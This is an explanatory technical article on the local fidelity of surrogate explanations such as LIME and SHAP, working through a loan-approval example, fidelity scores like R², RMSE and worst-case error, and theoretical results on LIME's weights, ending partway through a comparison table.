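# Local Fidelity: How Closely an Explanation Matches the Model It Explains, and How to Tell Users What It Misses

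## What a local explanation is and why it can be inaccurate

A local explanation is a short account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input. Hospitals, banks and courts rely on models that are too complicated for anyone to follow a prediction from start to finish, and some of these models are also trade secrets. Researchers call such a model a black box and write it f, because an outsider can only feed it inputs and read its outputs. A popular way to explain one of its predictions is to build a much simpler model, called the surrogate and written g, that imitates f on similar inputs, and then to interpret g instead. The surrogate is not guaranteed to imitate f well. The explanation's local fidelity is how closely g matches f near the input being explained, and it can be measured.

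An imaginary bank uses a model that reads ten columns from a loan application (income, existing debt, time in the current job, missed payments and so on) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The model gives one applicant 0.40. The bank lends at 0.65 and above, so it turns her down, and she asks why. Her file is the instance, x. A surrogate for her case might have two lines, one showing how much a large debt lowers the score and the other how much a short time in the job lowers it. She can understand both lines, but they may not describe what the bank's model does with files like hers.

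### How LIME builds the surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any f. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

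LIME first rewrites the instance in terms a person can read, called interpretable features. For a text, these are words, each present or absent. For a photograph, they are patches of similar pixels, each shown or greyed out. For a table, the software splits each numeric column into four ranges that hold equal shares of the data, so the applicant's debt becomes "debt in the top quarter" (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). The result is a row of ones and zeros, x′, and for the instance itself every entry is one.

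LIME then makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the instance with some of the ones switched to zero. For each column in a loan file, the software separately picks one of the four ranges at random and draws a value inside it. Each perturbation has two forms, a row of ones and zeros (z′) and a complete loan file that the bank's model can process (z). According to the LIME package's documentation, the default for tables is 5,000 perturbations.

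LIME sends each z to the bank's black-box model and records the output f(z). This is the only step that uses the model, and the running time depends on it. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for an image-recognition network.

Perturbations close to the instance should count for more than distant ones, so each gets a weight:

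πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the perturbation and the instance, and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1. The weight falls towards zero as D grows, and it falls faster when σ is smaller.

In the last step, fitting the explanation, Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K features with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. They relax the penalty gradually, letting in features until there are K. They then fit the weights of those features by weighted least squares, without the penalty. By default, the package instead adds features one at a time when K is six or less and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights. It allows up to ten features for tabular data and fits their weights by ridge regression, which shrinks weights without zeroing them. Garreau and von Luxburg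 found that the ridge penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 perturbations and an ordinary kernel width. Still, a published experiment that names LIME may have used either the paper's algorithm or the package's.

All of this is a practical way of solving one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is the family of surrogates under consideration, for instance all linear models. L is a measure of how unfaithful g is to f in the neighbourhood that the weights πₓ define. Ω(g) is a measure of how complex g is, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The explanation ξ(x) is the member of G with the smallest total. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted squared loss:

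L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

L is the sum, over all the perturbations, of the squared gap between the two models' outputs multiplied by the perturbation's weight. Ω is set to zero for any surrogate with at most K features and to infinity for any other, which puts a hard limit on complexity. A larger K permits a closer fit and a longer explanation. The procedure returns the most faithful surrogate in the family, but nothing in the formula requires L to be small, so even that surrogate may be a poor fit.

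Other methods use many of the same steps. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint gain among players. Its variant KernelSHAP computes them by solving a least-squares problem very close to LIME's, but with different sample weights. Rule methods such as Anchors and LORE return an if-then statement instead of a list of feature weights, sometimes with a guarantee about where the rule holds.

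### The warning in the 2016 paper

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, some interpretable features cannot express what the model responds to. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. Second, if f is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

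To address this, the paper also suggests estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the perturbations themselves and showing that estimate to the user. The same estimate could help in choosing among families of surrogates, such as a small tree where a linear model fails. The paper develops neither idea, and it leaves the choice among families to future work because linear explanations worked quite well in its experiments.

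The evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful is weaker than it sounds. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any instance, so that the truly important features were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But these models are among the easiest to explain, and finding the right features is weaker evidence of fidelity than matching the model's outputs. With each fit, the package does return one score, R², which is the share of the variance in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

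In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gave a good reason to measure the fidelity of every explanation, though she concluded that people should use simpler models instead. A surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has no grounds for trusting any of them. An average over many cases does not solve this problem, but a warning on the inaccurate explanations might.

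### Approximation error, sampling error and the wrong neighbourhood

Suppose the bank's model starts everyone at 0.70 and subtracts 0.30 only from those who have both a large debt and a short time in the job. The applicant has both, so the model gives her 0.40.

We can now fit a linear surrogate with one weight for each of the two features, counting the four possible combinations equally. The best fit subtracts 0.15 for the debt and 0.15 for the job, and it is off by 0.075 in all four cases. From these weights, the applicant would conclude that clearing her debt would raise the model's output from 0.40 to 0.55, which is still a refusal. In fact, it would raise the output to 0.70, and she would get the loan. The mismatch that remains however many perturbations LIME draws is called approximation error. Here it arises because a sum of separate weights cannot represent an effect that depends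 on the debt and the job together. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that even when f itself is linear, LIME's surrogate for tabular data generally retains some error at the instance.

Rudin goes further and argues that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, since it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. This seems right in the usual case, but it is a bit too strong for local explanations, because a surrogate can match f exactly in a small region and nowhere else. For example, if f is a decision tree, it returns a constant inside each of its cells, so a constant surrogate can match it exactly within one cell.

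Sampling error arises because the perturbations are random. A second run on the same file gives somewhat different weights, perhaps 0.13 and 0.17 where the first gave 0.15 and 0.15. Ribeiro and colleagues said the distance weights make their method fairly robust to this noise. Garreau and von Luxburg later proved that the surrogate's weights settle around a fixed value as the number of perturbations grows, and they derived a formula for that value. The distance between one run's weights and the fixed value is sampling error, and any mismatch with f that remains at the fixed value is approximation error. More perturbations reduce sampling error, but under Garreau and von Luxburg's bound, halving the tolerated deviation takes four times as many.

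A surrogate can be nearly free of both errors and still mislead because it was fitted to the wrong neighbourhood. In the loan example, the weight on debt is 0.30 times the share of the neighbourhood in which applicants have a short time in the job. If that share is half, the weight is 0.15. Under the package's default settings for a ten-column table, the share is about 27% after weighting, and the weight drops to 0.08. If the neighbourhood contains only people with a short time in the job, the weight is the full 0.30. The applicant presumably wants this last figure, because it is the effect of clearing her debt and changing nothing else. All three weights are for the same model and the same applicant. They differ because the neighbourhoods differ, so taking more samples would not make them agree.

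People also have different questions about a model. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, discuss a customer whom a model has refused credit. She may want to know how she differs from similar customers who got it, while a regulator looking at the same model wants signs of discrimination. They argue that the neighbourhood determines what the surrogate's weights mean, and that existing methods choose it in very different ways without basing the choice on the question being asked. LIME scatters points and weights them by distance. KernelSHAP holds subsets of the features fixed at the instance's values. LORE searches with a genetic algorithm for similar inputs on both sides of the model's decision boundary. When Poyiadzi and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP on one prediction of a random forest,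 the two explanations conflicted. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved more generally that when f is more complex than the available surrogates, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well will fit some other neighbourhood badly, so anyone asking for the best explanation has to specify a neighbourhood.

LIME's defaults for tables are also less local than its name suggests. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the sampled data as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, with the distance weights as a counterbalance. But the weights decrease only mildly with distance. Garreau and von Luxburg give the package's exponent as −D²/(2σ²), where D² is the number of columns whose values have moved to another range, and the documentation sets σ at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A perturbation that differs from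 the applicant in every column therefore still has a weight of 0.41. With ten columns and four ranges each, only about 18 of 5,000 perturbations should differ from her in three columns or fewer. LIME also draws each column separately, so it ignores correlations between columns and can produce loan files that no real person would submit.

*Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to set the kernel width. The documentation for a separate implementation, *LIME, from the ELI5 package*, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can yield opposite explanations. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, call many of these settings arbitrary and advise great care when the explanation depends heavily on them.

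Researchers have also classified the sources of inaccuracy in other ways. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling variance, sensitivity to settings, and variation from one data point to another. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) adds the black-box model's uncertainty about its prediction. Knab and colleagues treat locality, fidelity and stability as separate issues, but note that bad sampling can cause poor fidelity, as can too simple a surrogate. Sorting by cause is useful because the remedies differ. A richer surrogate or a smaller region can reduce approximation error, and more perturbations can reduce sampling error. If the neighbourhood is mismatched, someone has to decide what the user is asking.

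### An unfaithful explanation and a wrong prediction

All of these errors concern how well the explanation matches the bank's model, not whether the model is right about the applicant. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes explanation accuracy (whether an explanation correctly reflects how a system reached its output) from decision accuracy (whether the output is correct). Measures of fidelity treat the black-box model's output as the truth, or the "oracle", as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls it. If the bank's model badly misjudges who repays, a perfect surrogate will reproduce the misjudgement. The bank may also be right to refuse an applicant who would have defaulted, yet give her an explanation that has little to do with how the model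 scored her.

A faithful explanation of a bad model can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, and LIME's explanation of a misclassified husky highlighted the snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards.

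However, a surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same features. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a surrogate built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately and still give a false account of how the model makes them. LIME is partly protected from this error because it varies each column independently, which is also why it produces implausible loan files. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with this sampling, a column the model ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. A more realistic sampler that kept the correlations could lose that protection.

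## How the fit of an explanation is scored

In the loan example, the surrogate's predicted repayment probability differs from that of the bank's model by 7.5 percentage points in each of the four combinations of debt and time in the job. Whether that is a good fit depends on the score. The typical error is 7.5 percentage points, the R² is 0.67, and the surrogate agrees with the bank's model about whether to lend in only two of the four cases. Researchers call all of these quantities "fidelity", and they also apply the word to some tests that don't use the surrogate's outputs.

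### Squared loss, RMSE and R²

Most scores start from the gap e(z) = f(z) − g(z′), which is the difference between the two models' outputs at one perturbation. In this notation, the weighted squared loss that LIME minimises is L = Σ πₓ(z) · e(z)². L works well for choosing between two surrogates on the same perturbations, because the smaller total is the better fit. It is a poor number to show anyone. With every weight set to 1, L is 0.0225 over the four combinations in the loan example and about 28 over 5,000 perturbations spread evenly across them, for the same surrogate. L also falls when someone narrows the kernel, because the weights shrink whether or not the fit improves. *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (2024), which adapts LIME to models of three-dimensional shapes, divides its weighted losses by the number of perturbations. That solves the first problem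 but not the second. Dividing by the sum of the weights solves both, and taking the square root returns the result to the units of f. The result is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( Σ πₓ(z) · e(z)² / Σ πₓ(z) )

The loan surrogate's RMSE is 0.075, which the applicant can compare with the 0.25 gap between her score and the bank's threshold. But RMSE is an average, so it can hide a rare, large error. A surrogate that is exact for 99% of the neighbourhood and wrong by 0.75 for the other 1% also has an RMSE of 0.075.

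Averaging the gaps without squaring them is worse, because positive and negative gaps cancel. *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* includes such a measure, a "mean loss" defined as the absolute difference between the average of f and the average of g. The loan surrogate is too high in two combinations and too low in the other two, so its mean loss is zero. Any unweighted least-squares fit with an intercept has a mean loss of zero on its own fitting points.

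R² compares the surrogate with a constant:

R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) · e(z)² / Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of f's outputs. In the loan example, those outputs have a variance of 0.0169 and the surrogate leaves 0.0056, or a third, unexplained, so R² is 0.67. A score of 1 is a perfect match. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) points out that R² has no lower limit and that a negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant. If f is constant throughout the neighbourhood, R² is undefined, even though a constant surrogate would match f perfectly.

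R² has no units, so people can compare it across models that predict different things, but it doesn't show how large the errors are or which part of the model's behaviour the explanation misses. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to whole neural networks and found that some had a high R² but did not reproduce the networks' gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the data less well than a linear model trained on it directly. The small share of variance that a surrogate misses may be the reason for using a complicated model.

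### When R² and RMSE disagree

A one-feature model, f(x) = x², is enough to make the two scores give opposite verdicts. Take a neighbourhood that runs from a − r to a + r around an instance a, with every point in it equally likely, and write u for the distance from a. Then

f = a² + 2au + u²

The best straight line has slope 2a. It cannot follow the curved term u², so it replaces that term with its average, r²/3. The gap left over is u² − r²/3, which has an RMSE of 2r²/(3√5), or about 0.298r². This depends only on the width of the neighbourhood and not on where it is. The variance of f does depend on where it is, because the curve is steeper further from zero, and the result is

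R² = 15a² / (15a² + r²)

| Instance | Half-width r | R² | RMSE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| x = 1 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

At x = 0 with r = 0.1, the surrogate is a flat line. A user would correctly conclude that small changes in x make almost no difference, since f never exceeds 0.01 there. Yet R² is zero, the same as for a surrogate that explains nothing. At x = 1 with r = 1, R² is 0.94, but the RMSE is a hundred times larger and the surrogate returns 1.33 at the instance, where f is 1. A user who accepts only explanations with R² above 0.9 would reject the first surrogate and keep the second.

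RMSE isn't always the better guide. An error of 0.30 is large for a repayment probability but negligible for a house price in dollars. A low RMSE may also only mean that f barely changes in the neighbourhood, in which case a constant would fit nearly as well.

R² and RMSE also disagree in practice. *Geo-SMILE* (2026), a method for explaining geographical models, fits two surrogates for each city, labelled "Feature" and "Geo". For Chicago, the Feature surrogate has both the higher R² (0.936 against 0.850) and the higher weighted RMSE (0.0184 against 0.0028). For Hull, the two have almost the same R², 0.906 and 0.903, but their weighted RMSEs are 0.3702 and 0.0040. The outputs may be on different scales, in which case the RMSEs are not directly comparable, but a reader who sees only the R² column would not know to check. Giving more weight to perturbations near the instance also changes the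 score, lowering R² from 0.886 to 0.842 for Seattle's Geo surrogate.

### Agreement of labels and worst-case error

The bank's applicant cares about a decision, so it seems natural to ask how often the two models reach the same one. Label agreement is

A = Σ πₓ(z) · 1[same label] / Σ πₓ(z)

where 1[same label] equals one if f(z) and g(z′) fall on the same side of the threshold and zero otherwise.

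Suppose the bank would refuse everyone in the applicant's neighbourhood, with scores that range from 0.05 to 0.60. A surrogate that returns 0.40 for every file agrees with the model's decisions 100% of the time, but it explains nothing because it contains no features, and its R² is zero or less. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) notes that most points near an instance will normally share its class, and criticises an earlier framework, LEAF, for scoring fidelity with F1, a measure of classification accuracy. Near the boundary, label agreement is too strict. If f returns 0.51 and g returns 0.49, they count as a complete mismatch even though the scores are nearly identical.

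*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* instead scales the absolute gap by a constant, subtracts the result from one, and averages over the neighbourhood. This avoids both faults but tends to give high scores even to poor fits. With the constant set to 1, the loan surrogate scores 0.925, but a surrogate that returns the average output, 0.625, for every applicant still scores 0.89.

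Still, label agreement can reveal errors that the other scores miss. The loan surrogate gives 0.625 to an applicant with only one of the two problems, just under the bank's threshold of 0.65, while the model gives 0.70. The surrogate therefore gets the decision wrong for everyone who has fixed only one problem, which is the case our applicant wants to know about.

Worst-case error is the largest gap anywhere in the neighbourhood:

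E_max = max |f(z) − g(z′)|

The worst-case error, E_max, is the only one of these scores that limits the error for a particular input. It also limits how badly a user can misjudge the effect of a change. She estimates that effect by comparing two of the surrogate's predictions, and the error in the difference can be twice E_max, because the surrogate may be too high for one input and too low for the other. In the loan example, a worst-case error of 0.075 can become an error of 0.15 in the predicted effect of clearing the debt.

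But one odd input, however unlikely, can determine the whole worst-case score. If f jumps by 0.30 at some point, as a decision tree can, any surrogate without a jump there has a worst-case error of at least 0.15, no matter how small the neighbourhood is. Worst-case error also needs a region with a definite edge, which LIME's weights do not supply because they never reach zero. Sampling can only find a lower limit for worst-case error. If a surrogate fails badly on one input in 10,000, 5,000 random perturbations have about a 61% chance of missing every failure. Methods that guarantee a minimum fidelity over a region have to deal with this problem.

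The choice of score also changes which surrogate is best. For x², the least-squares line is off by at most 2r²/3. Raising the line by r²/6 reduces the largest error to r²/2, the smallest possible for a straight line, but increases the RMSE.

### Scoring on the fitting sample or on fresh perturbations

The LIME package computes R² on the same perturbations it uses to fit the surrogate, and the estimate that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed would use them too. Scoring on those points requires no extra queries to f, but it tends to overstate the surrogate's fit because least squares has already adjusted the weights to chance patterns in them.

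The size of the advantage is easy to work out when there is nothing to find. Suppose the ten features in a surrogate have no relationship with f's outputs, which vary like random noise. Each fitted weight will nonetheless capture a little of the variation by chance. With p features, an intercept and n equally weighted perturbations, the expected R² is

p / (n − 1)

For 10 features and 100 perturbations, this is 10/99, or about 0.10. On new perturbations, the same surrogate would predict worse than a constant, with an R² of about −0.12 if the features are normally distributed.

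Choosing the features inflates R² further. If LIME picks the ten best of 50 uncorrelated features using the same 100 perturbations, the R² on those points rises to about 0.33, even when none of the features is related to the model's output. Adjusted R², a standard correction, exactly removes the inflation from fitting a fixed set of features, on average, but it does not account for the search among features.

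With the package's default of 5,000 perturbations for tables, 10/4,999 is only 0.002, so this source of error is negligible before selection. It matters when someone draws fewer perturbations to limit queries to the model, or when the kernel is narrow. If 100 of the 5,000 perturbations carry nearly all the weight, the fit behaves as if there were only 100.

The remedy is to draw new points, query f on them and score the surrogate there. *ABLE* (2025) generates points around each instance by adding bounded random noise, fits its local model on some of them and computes R² on the rest. *Geo-SMILE* also keeps its test points out of the fit. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, generate 50,000 points around every instance and compute the RMSE between the probabilities that f and the surrogate assign to them. They draw the points from the distance kernel, so nearby points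 are more common and the formula needs no weights. At the speed LIME reached on a random forest, 50,000 more queries would take about half a minute. Fewer points are enough to estimate an average. If no squared difference between f and the surrogate exceeds 1, then 1,000 new points estimate the mean squared error with a standard error of at most 0.016.

Scoring on fresh points corrects for luck, but it does not settle which neighbourhood to use, and the score can mislead if the fresh points come from a different neighbourhood than the fitting points. In the experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, LIME's average RMSE for a neural network on breast-cancer data is 0.985 at the default kernel width. The outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always returned 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5, and LIME cannot have an error as high as 0.985 on the sample it was fitted to. The most likely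 cause is that LIME fits its line to points scattered across the whole feature space, while the test points come from a ball around the instance. A user who cares about the ball can learn from such a score that LIME's line fits poorly there, but can learn little about how well another line could fit. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) handles the choice of neighbourhood by stating a radius for the test points and then varying it.

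### An exact match at the instance

A surrogate can match the model exactly at the instance being explained and still be wrong about everything nearby. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) uses "neighborhood-fidelity" for the error over a distribution of inputs around the instance, and "point-fidelity" for the same error when the distribution contains only the instance.

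For x² at x = 1, every straight line through (1, 1) has a point-fidelity error of zero. This includes the line with slope −2, even though the slope of x² there is 2. Over a neighbourhood with r = 1, that line has an RMSE of 2.35 and an R² of −2.9.

SHAP's explanations always pass this test, because the method requires the baseline and the features' contributions to add up to f(x). If the baseline is a loan applicant with neither problem, whose score is 0.70, then our applicant's Shapley values are −0.15 for the debt and −0.15 for the job, and 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40. These match the linear surrogate's weights, and they mislead her about clearing her debt in the same way. Contributions of −0.29 and −0.01 would also pass, because the test checks only the sum and not how the method divides the 0.30 drop between the debt and the job, which is the part she reads.

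Some published fidelity scores check only this sum. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, define SHAP fidelity as

1 − MSE(f(X), φ₀ + Σ φᵢ(X)) / Var(f(X))

MSE is the mean squared error, φ₀ is the baseline, and φᵢ(X) are the contributions, calculated separately for each instance. The formula looks like R², but it applies each explanation only to its own instance. For a neural network that predicts buildings' energy use, the score is 0.998, which mostly confirms that the arithmetic worked. The contributions are much less stable under small changes to the input, scoring 0.719 out of 1.

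Nanduri and colleagues define LIME's fidelity differently, as the weighted R² over each instance's perturbations. They report that LIME does not work well on the energy network because the relationship between building type and energy use is so non-linear. Their results tables list fidelity only for SHAP, so the 0.998 does not show that local explanations of that network are accurate in general.

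### The other test called fidelity

A different test with the same name asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest really affect the model. The tester removes them from the instance, perhaps by replacing them with averages, and measures how far f's output moves. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of models that read financial text, uses

Fi₊(k) = E | f(x) − f(x without its k most important features) |

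and a matching score, Fi₋(k), for the k least important. Removing important features should change the output a lot, and removing unimportant ones should hardly change it.

Replacing our applicant's large debt with a small one raises the model's output from 0.40 to 0.70, so Fi₊(1) is 0.30. This is good evidence that the debt matters. But the result would be the same whether the explanation gave the debt a weight of 0.08, 0.15 or 0.30, as long as the debt ranked first. The removal test depends only on the ranking, so it cannot detect the error in the weight that leads her to expect another refusal. However, it can detect an error that R² misses. In Rudin's example of a surrogate built on race, the surrogate's outputs match the model's fairly well, but removing race from the model's input would change nothing because the model never used it.

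Several recent papers group the two tests together. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), on explaining models in mobile-phone networks, measures fidelity with local R² and with a second test that keeps the top features, sets the rest to zero and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, review LIME's loss alongside measures such as region perturbation and "faithfulness correlation". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes faithfulness correlation as checking whether the combined weights of a group of features track the change in output from replacing that group. Doubling every weight leaves a correlation unchanged, so this measure too can miss an explanation that gets the size of every effect wrong. The same paper reconstructs eight such measures and argues that "faithfulness"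 is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. That seems right, and it means readers can learn very little from a score without knowing its formula.

The danger is clearest in Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They propose an audit that gives each explanation a robustness score, for how little it changes when noise perturbs the input, and a fidelity score based on removal. The average of the two is a "Trust Score". They tried it on models that predict chronic malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features, with 253 records in all, and audited SHAP and LIME on 30 test instances. Their fidelity formula is

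F_k = 1 − | f(x) − f(x without its top k features) | / ( |f(x)| + ε )

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. By this formula, a score of 1 means that removing the supposedly important features had no effect, which is a bad sign. The paper interprets it the other way round: a fidelity near 1 is supposed to mean that removal noticeably shifts the prediction.

This reverses at least one comparison. For the neural network, LIME's F₃ is 0.984 and SHAP's is 0.839, and Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that LIME's top three features are important to the network. According to the formula, however, removing those three features changed the output by 1.6% on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. LIME also gets the higher Trust Score, 0.812 to SHAP's 0.729. Subtracting each fidelity score from one before calculating the Trust Score would put SHAP ahead, 0.47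 to 0.43.

Another of their results can also be read differently. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, fidelity stays at about 0.620 whether they remove the top 3 features or the top 82. They attribute this to an overconfident model and say that the metric can no longer separate good explanations from bad ones. But the top 82 include the top 3, so the scores would also be flat if the model relied on very few features and both explainers had found them, which would be a success. Removing three random features for comparison would help show which reading is correct.

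None of these scores is comparable to a surrogate's R². Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report a fidelity of 0.860 for their surrogate on a dataset of iris flowers, which means that it reproduced 86% of the variance in the model's outputs around an instance. Ralinirina and colleagues report a similar number, an F₃ of 0.858 for SHAP on a random forest, but theirs means that a prediction moved by 14% when three features were removed.

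## What mathematical analysis proves about the fit

A straight line fits any smooth curve well if the neighbourhood is small enough, and a short calculation shows how small it has to be. Suppose f depends on one feature and its slope changes by at most H per unit of distance, so that H is a limit on its curvature. The tangent line at the instance has the right value and the right slope there. At a distance u, the slope of the curve differs from that of the tangent by at most Hu. Adding up these differences from 0 to r gives

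|f − tangent| ≤ Hr²/2

Halving r therefore quarters the bound. With several features, the same bound holds if H limits the curvature in every direction. For x², H is 2, so the bound is r², which the tangent's error reaches at the edge of the neighbourhood. The least-squares line has the smallest RMSE of any line, so its RMSE is no larger than the tangent's and cannot exceed Hr²/2 either.

Using the bound requires knowing H and knowing that f is smooth, and someone who can't see inside the model knows neither. Many neural networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at creases, and near a crease the tangent's error may shrink only in proportion to r.

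### Models with steps

Decision trees, and ensembles that add or average many of them, have steps instead of slopes, so the bound does not hold for them. Suppose the bank's model has a cut-off for debt at $20,000, and consider only applicants with a short time in the job. The output is 0.70 for debts below the cut-off and 0.40 for debts above it. For someone exactly at the cut-off, the least-squares line over a neighbourhood of half-width r has a slope of −0.225/r, an RMSE of 0.075 and an R² of 0.75. Neither score depends on r, so narrowing the neighbourhood from $10,000 to $5,000 on either side does not improve the fit, but it doubles the apparent effect of each $1,000 of debt from 2.25 to 4.5 percentage points.

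If our applicant owes $21,000, the error disappears once r is less than $1,000. The surrogate is then a flat line that matches the model exactly. She would conclude that her debt makes no difference, although paying off $1,000 of it would get her the loan.

A forest of a thousand trees may have steps so small that a line fits well across many of them. The curvature bound cannot guarantee this, so the fit has to be measured in each case.

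### What LIME's weights converge to

LIME's surrogate for tables is not a tangent, because its features record only whether each column is still in the instance's range, or bin. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* works out what its weights converge to in an easy case. The black-box model is linear, with slope aⱼ in column j. The perturbations follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every column, the bins are that distribution's quantiles, and the kernel uses ordinary distance. LIME applies no penalty and selects no features. The paper's formula contains Gaussian integrals, but it simplifies to

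βⱼ = aⱼ · (mean of column j inside the instance's bin − mean outside it)

where βⱼ is the surrogate's weight on column j and both means use the kernel's weights.

The proof uses the fact that least-squares weights depend on the perturbations only through a few averages. Each average approaches its expected value as the number of perturbations grows. LIME draws the columns independently, so the expected values are simple enough that one can solve the equations for the weights by hand.

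The weight is proportional to the model's slope, as it should be, but the factor in brackets varies between columns. In one of the paper's experiments, f is 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the two columns matter equally. Yet at a kernel width of 1, their weights are about 11.4 and −4.1, and at a width of 0.53, the second weight is zero.

The formula shows why. After weighting, the perturbations centre on a point between the average of the data and the instance, and a narrower kernel moves that centre towards the instance. When the centre reaches the midpoint of the bin, the means inside and outside the bin are equal and the weight is zero. This happens when

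σ² = s² · (xⱼ − m) / (m − μ)

Here σ is the kernel width, m is the bin's midpoint, and μ and s are the column's mean and standard deviation. The right-hand side must be positive, so m must lie between μ and xⱼ. With quartile bins, for example, a value half a standard deviation above the mean gets zero weight at a kernel width of about 0.69 standard deviations. At narrower widths the weight has the wrong sign, because most of the perturbations outside the bin that are close enough to count then lie just above it.

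This result is for a simplified LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg later analysed the package's defaults, in which distance is the number of columns that have moved to another bin. Their theorem covers any bounded model, and for a linear one the limit becomes

βⱼ = aⱼ · (mean in the instance's bin − average of the other bins' means)

Under the default weighting, the kernel width no longer has any effect, so it cannot make the explanation miss a column that a linear model uses. The number of bins still can. In the paper's example, the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the instance is near the middle. With four bins the weights are clearly different from zero, but with five they almost all vanish, because the instance is now in a central bin whose mean equals the average of the others.

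Skewed data can cause the same problem with the default four bins. Suppose the sampled debts in the four bins average $1,000, $3,000, $6,000 and $14,000. For an applicant in the third bin, the other three averages also have a mean of $6,000, so the explanation gives her debt a weight of zero however steeply the model penalises debt.

For non-linear models, the kernel width matters even under the defaults. Garreau and von Luxburg show a model of wine data for which one of the explanation's weights changes sign as the width varies, and they recommend wide kernels to avoid this. That is reasonable advice for stability, but a wider kernel makes the explanation less local. They also prove that two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the top quarter of debts starts at $20,000, applicants who owe $21,000 and $90,000 and share all their other bins would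 get the same weights.

The theorem gives a number of perturbations that is enough to bring the weights close to their limit, but the number is far too large to use. For a ten-column table, default settings and a model that returns probabilities, the formula requires more than 10²⁰ perturbations to keep the whole set of weights within 0.1 of its limit with 95% probability. Yet in the paper's experiments, the default of 5,000 gave weights close to the predicted ones. The theorem is therefore good evidence of where the weights settle, but almost no evidence of how many perturbations they need to get there. *GLIME* (2023) has a similar bound for features that are either on or off. It grows more than sixteenfold with each added feature and very rapidly as the kernel narrows, but here too fewer perturbations may be enough.

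The same approach works for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limiting weights and finds them sensible for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth image models, the weight of each patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over that patch. Integrated gradients average the model's slope along a path from a blank image to the real one.

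### One problem with different neighbourhoods and losses

Han and colleagues showed that eight popular explanation methods all find the linear surrogate with the smallest expected loss over some neighbourhood. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and loss they use.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Instance plus normally distributed noise | Squared gap in outputs |
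| SmoothGrad | Instance plus normally distributed noise | Squared gap in slopes |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Squared gap in slopes |
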